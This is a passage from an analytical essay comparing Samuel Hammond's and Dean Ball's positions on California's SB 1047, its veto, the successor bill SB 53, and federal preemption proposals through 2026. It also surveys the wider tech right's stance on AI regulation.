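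That is close to the central idea of SB 1047, especially the August text, with its $100 million floor. It is also close to what FAI called "perfectly sensible" about three weeks later. The similarity makes Hammond a more plausible author of FAI's post, but it is far from proof, since colleagues share arguments. His views on open source make him a less plausible one. He considered open source mostly a red herring and expected the best closed models to pull further ahead of the open ones, whereas the post treats the effect on open models as one of the bill's main faults.

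The theses also contain reasons to oppose the bill. Hammond called most proposed AI regulations ill-conceived or premature, and thought it unwise to write comprehensive laws while the technology was changing so fast. He also seems to have argued that states should generally leave AI regulation alone. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that this would be best, but added his own defence of SB 1047 as a second-best measure because Congress was unlikely to act.

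### Hammond on the veto

Hammond's known comments on the final bill come from the days after Newsom vetoed it. In posts on X, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he complained that Newsom wanted a law covering all AI models, when the risk was greatest at the frontier. He wrote that the bill's opponents "will regret not accepting the narrow approach when they had the chance".

He blamed a slogan popular among those opponents, "safety isn't a model property". People who used it argued that harm depends on how someone uses a model, so the law should regulate uses rather than models. Hammond thought they had given Newsom a reason to regulate far more of the industry. California had "shot down the bill tailored to whistleblowers and catastrophic risk", and he predicted that its next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", a reference to the actors' union.

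Ball conceded that Hammond "isn't wrong that worse bills are possible", but wanted the technology's defenders to be "smarter, friendlier, and less cynical". Ball then said he suspected that Newsom had announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. Hammond asked why that suspicion was not cynical if it was cynical to take Newsom's request for a wider law at face value.

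These posts support describing Hammond as more sympathetic to the bill than Ball was. He described its purpose favourably and thought its opponents had made a mistake. But his argument rested on comparing the bill with what was likely to come next, and someone can prefer a bill on those grounds while still thinking it flawed. He did not say that he had wanted Newsom to sign it, or that the August amendments had made it a good law. He does not appear to have endorsed any version of SB 1047.

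The theses and the posts together suggest that he would have accepted the August bill over a broad law on uses of AI. It is much less clear whether he would have chosen it over no state law, given his doubts about states regulating AI.

Hammond and Ball discussed the veto again on FAI's podcast, in The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024), released on 3 October. The episode's description introduced Ball as a non-resident fellow at FAI and a research fellow at Mercatus, so he and Hammond were very likely colleagues by the week of the veto. Ball's FAI affiliation therefore began earlier than the 2025 biographies could show. It probably began after 21 May, when the same podcast introduced him only as a Mercatus fellow.

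## Where they parted, and the wider tech right

Ball and Hammond agreed on more than their quarrel over the veto suggested. Both thought AI might upend society within a few decades and distrusted sweeping laws written early. They differed over how soon to act on a danger nobody can yet measure, how responsible a developer should be for what others do with its model, and what to do while Congress does nothing. Ball has since moved on all three, mostly towards positions Hammond held in 2024.

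### How much evidence to wait for

Hammond thought uncertainty was a reason to start early. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* he defended using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to make frontier laboratories report on their models. He considered this prudent even if one doubted that very powerful AI was close, because of its "option value", meaning that a government that knows what the laboratories are building can decide later how to respond.

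Ball thought the same uncertainty was a reason to wait, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he worried that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement.

Ball gave the example of continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. He did not want a law that assumed how companies would achieve it. They might give models an enormous working memory, which would change little for regulators, or models might update their own parameters as they work, which would create very different risks.

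The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if a government waits for a clear view of the danger, it may have no time left to build institutions. Ball answered that democratic governments should generally react to events. He made an exception for well-defined threats, such as the ability of future quantum computers to break today's encryption, and thought biosecurity and cybersecurity partly qualified. But he said that being 60 or 70 percent confident in a picture of the future was not enough to impose policies on everyone else.

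That standard suits ordinary policy better than rare catastrophes, since a government that prepared only for likely events would never prepare for a pandemic. Ball partly accepted this. He also told Wiblin that governments are best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, because markets and insurance may not handle them well.

In August 2024 Ball promised to change his mind if the evidence changed. By his own account, the evidence changed within about a month, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Using the model convinced him that superhuman mathematical reasoning and coding were "well within sight". He told Wiblin that improved versions of such models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

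Hammond had expected something like o1. He wrote in his theses that AI would need methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, to exceed human-level reasoning. He also thought people had dismissed the threats from such systems too soon. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so Hammond had already taken into account the development that changed Ball's mind.

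The clearest result of Ball's change of mind was his support for SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier AI. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* called it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. The bill required the largest developers to publish and follow their safety policies and protected whistleblowers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. It applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It omitted SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, and legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes.

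Ball called the result "a good example of saner heads prevailing". He doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies, but told Transformer that the bill could still be worth passing.

It is hard to say how much of this shift came from new evidence. SB 53 lacked several of the provisions Ball had most disliked, and he said he and SB 1047's supporters had come to understand each other better. He had favoured reporting requirements since February 2024. He did not say that o1 would have led him to support SB 1047 itself.

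His account of 2024 has also softened. He told 80,000 Hours that the last amendments were "quite productive" and left him "moderately opposed", and that by then he could see "a plausible case" for the bill. At the time, he wrote that his main criticisms had hardly changed since February. He also argued that the veto had done little harm, because there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence because catastrophes are rare, and the bill's annual audits would not have begun until 2026.

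Hammond and Ball also disagreed about how to choose which developers to regulate. Hammond called training computation an imperfect but robust measure of capability, with "the immense virtue of simplicity". Ball expected computing thresholds to "age really poorly" and preferred to use a company's spending on research and development. As Wiblin summarized the argument, companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and they are more inclined to overstate it than to hide it. They disagreed mostly about measurement, because Hammond wanted the thresholds to "pick out the AGI labs" and Ball wanted to reach the same companies.

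Ball and Hammond thus differed over how much evidence to require from the leading laboratories. Both would have made the laboratories disclose what they were building, but in the spring of 2024 Hammond was ready to require safety tests as well. SB 53 resembles what he proposed, but it is a state law, so his theses don't show what he thought of it.

### Who answers for misuse

Under the preemption bill that Ball helped draft in 2024, courts would presume that a model's user, not its developer, was responsible for misuse. By September 2025 he thought this was inadequate for the worst cases. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, he said, it would be little comfort that the terrorist was legally liable. He said AI companies also had a responsibility to mitigate well-known dangers.

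Ball had also come to see lawsuits as a useful part of AI governance. They could make companies pay for harm their products cause, and let the law develop case by case. He still thought SB 1047's liability provisions had been premature. These views are consistent if he trusted judges ruling on real disputes more than legislators trying to anticipate them. But the final bill used a reasonable-care test, which judges already apply.

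Hammond did not propose a rule in his theses for who should pay. For lesser harms such as deepfakes, he relied mainly on defensive technology and on institutions adapting. He thought it pointless to restrict capabilities that were already cheap or widely available, and wrote that no major open model had been dangerous so far.

Hammond took a harder line on future frontier models. He predicted that within two years they would have capabilities that even many advocates of open source would consider too dangerous to release. In *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain’t One*, Mowshowitz put the chance that those advocates would change their minds before an actual catastrophe at about 25 percent. Hammond also said that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony". The comparison implies that whoever releases a dangerous model is to blame, which is close to the view of developers' duties that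 Ball had resisted in 2024.

They disagreed more deeply about how widely available AI would affect freedom. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he had entered the field partly to defend open source, because he feared concentrated power. He thought a company like OpenAI could become so valuable that it dominated everyone else, and that open models would spread some of that power. In public he had talked more about innovation, because he thought people would accept that argument more easily.

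Both men wanted to avoid an overbearing state, and Ball saw open models as protection against concentrated power. Hammond feared that spreading AI as widely as possible could instead help to concentrate power, because it might cause irreversible harms that would lead people to demand "ubiquitous surveillance and social control". This comes closest to a difference of principle, though it rests on a prediction that could prove wrong. Ball acknowledged this himself, saying "Maybe open source is actually terrible."

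### California or Congress

In his theses, Hammond advised states to modernise their own services, set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under relaxed rules, and avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations". Taken literally, that last point counts against SB 1047, so his regret after the veto makes most sense if he saw the bill as a second-best option. In his reply to the theses, Mowshowitz had already suggested that SB 1047 could serve as a template for a federal law, though he worried that California might not defer to that law once it passed.

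In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to impose a moratorium on state AI laws without replacing them with a federal safety law. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee co-sponsored a five-year compromise, then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Center for American Progress, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The result supported the doubts David Rubenstein had raised with Ball in 2024 about whether Congress would ever pass a federal safety law.

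Ball was working at the White House at the time, so his writing from before and after is a better guide to his own view. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in February, Ball (2025) warned about a different kind of law, the rules against "algorithmic discrimination" that more than a dozen states were considering or implementing. A business that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance would have to write risk plans and impact assessments. He cited a European estimate that similar rules would normally add 5 to 15 percent to a company's spending on AI. He also feared that members of Congress would be reluctant to override such laws once their own states had passed them.

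By September, Ball said he cared much more about federal preemption of laws that protect occupations than of frontier safety bills like SB 53. He gave the example of Nevada and Illinois, which had barred chatbots from providing mental health services. This almost reversed his priorities of June 2024, when he had worried more about rules for models than about rules for their uses.

The change also brought Ball closer to Hammond, who had written in 2024 that regulating technology by "use" or "risk" often produces much broader rules. Hammond's example was the EU's AI Act, which Ball later accused the states of copying.

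Hammond's prediction after the veto was partly right. Broad state bills did spread, but Colorado had passed the first of these algorithmic discrimination laws in May 2024, months before the veto. Ball traced the rest to years of concern about biased algorithms and to a working group of state legislators, so it would be wrong to blame SB 1047's opponents for them. California's next frontier safety law, SB 53, was narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

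Ball still wanted federal preemption. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he proposed his own version and praised President Trump's July 2025 call for a national framework. Trump then called for a single federal standard in November and issued an executive order in December, according to Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung argued that displacing state laws would still take a bipartisan compromise.

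In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft Great American AI Act that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report on new models before deploying them, and report accidents to a federal centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These requirements resemble those of SB 53, which suggests that a California law did become something of a template for Congress, as Mowshowitz had hoped.

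The trade did not satisfy everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

The draft would also have federally licensed "independent verification organizations" audit the frontier developers. Ball had helped to develop this approach with the nonprofit Fathom, where his website's *Biography* lists him as a policy fellow. He imagined the government chartering and occasionally auditing several private bodies that would supervise the laboratories. These bodies could warn a company about a practice that broke no rule but might lead to trouble, as American bank supervisors do.

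Ball preferred this to a central regulator because he still expected threatened professions to use any such office for their own ends. Private auditors would only partly solve that problem, since interest groups could still pressure whoever grants the licences. Ball said he was only about 65 to 70 percent happy with the idea.

Neither Ball nor Hammond appears to have taken a position on SB 813, a California bill on independent auditing. Ball's work with Fathom does not amount to an endorsement of the bill. He expected the group to draft legislation, but said he generally did not endorse bills and was there to help design institutions.

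Ball's view of the risks may have changed since his 2025 interview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with what Bullock called unprecedented cyber capabilities, and Trump administration officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them more seriously. Mythos is the kind of evidence that Ball said in 2024 could change his mind. He does not appear to have discussed SB 1047 at length since the interview. Since July he has worked for OpenAI, which the federal draft would regulate. Hammond, now also FAI's director of AI policy, does not appear to have published a retrospective on the bill.

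### Others on the right

Elon Musk was the most prominent figure on the tech right to support SB 1047. In August 2024 he called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, citing the risk that AI posed to the public (Fortune, 2024). He went further than Hammond, who is not known to have called for the bill to become law. Musk's own company, xAI, was building large models and might have had to comply.

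Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology start-ups, opposed the bill. Speaking for what it called "Little Tech", the firm argued that the liability provisions would stifle small companies and discourage developers from releasing the open models that many of those companies build on. Ball had made much the same argument in February. In July, another article in Fortune (2024) listed the firm among a broad group of critics that also included much of Big Tech and several leading AI researchers.

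Ball disagreed with much of this group over SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, which he supported. Transformer reported that many opponents of SB 1047 were quietly telling Wiener's office that the new bill would create needless paperwork and expose trade secrets.

In *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a Heritage Foundation research associate also worried about small companies but blamed the largest ones. The article argued that SB 1047 would create "insurmountable barriers to entry" and that technology giants were using regulation to crush open-source rivals. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI and much of Big Tech opposed the bill. The article also acknowledged that the bill now covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which would have spared most small firms. Hammond had rejected the article's argument in his theses. The writer recommended regulating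 how people use AI, the approach that Hammond later blamed for the veto.

Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future was chiefly hostile to the AI safety movement. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, he conceded that the August amendments had improved the bill's treatment of criminal liability. But he thought the bill still punished AI research instead of people who misuse AI, and he said it served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" whose fears of human extinction had no basis. He referred readers to Ball's "excellent article" for a list of the changes. Chau and Ball's alliance against the bill did not depend on a shared view of the danger. They had drafted a preemption bill together, yet two months after the August amendments Ball wrote in TIME with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people warning about such risks.

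Ball and Hammond are a poor sample of the tech right, since both are policy writers who publish long arguments and have ties to the same think tank. Their work shows that someone on the tech right could take superintelligence seriously and still oppose SB 1047, or doubt most AI regulation and still regret the veto, but it doesn't show how common either view was.

Hammond wrote in 2024 that the lobby for faster AI development in Washington was far larger than the lobby for safety. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political fund that Transformer described as aiming to discourage AI regulation. Legislators in those years were probably more aware of this opposition to regulation than of Hammond's position.

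The wider right is even more divided. Hammond noted that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, saw AI as a serious threat to human existence. Ball said that people who fear an AI catastrophe fit in better on the right than on the left, where many critics of technology companies doubt that AI will become very important. But Bannon and Blackburn are populists who distrust the technology industry, so their views are poor evidence that the investors and technologists who make up most of the tech right are divided. Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence, because he belongs to that group.
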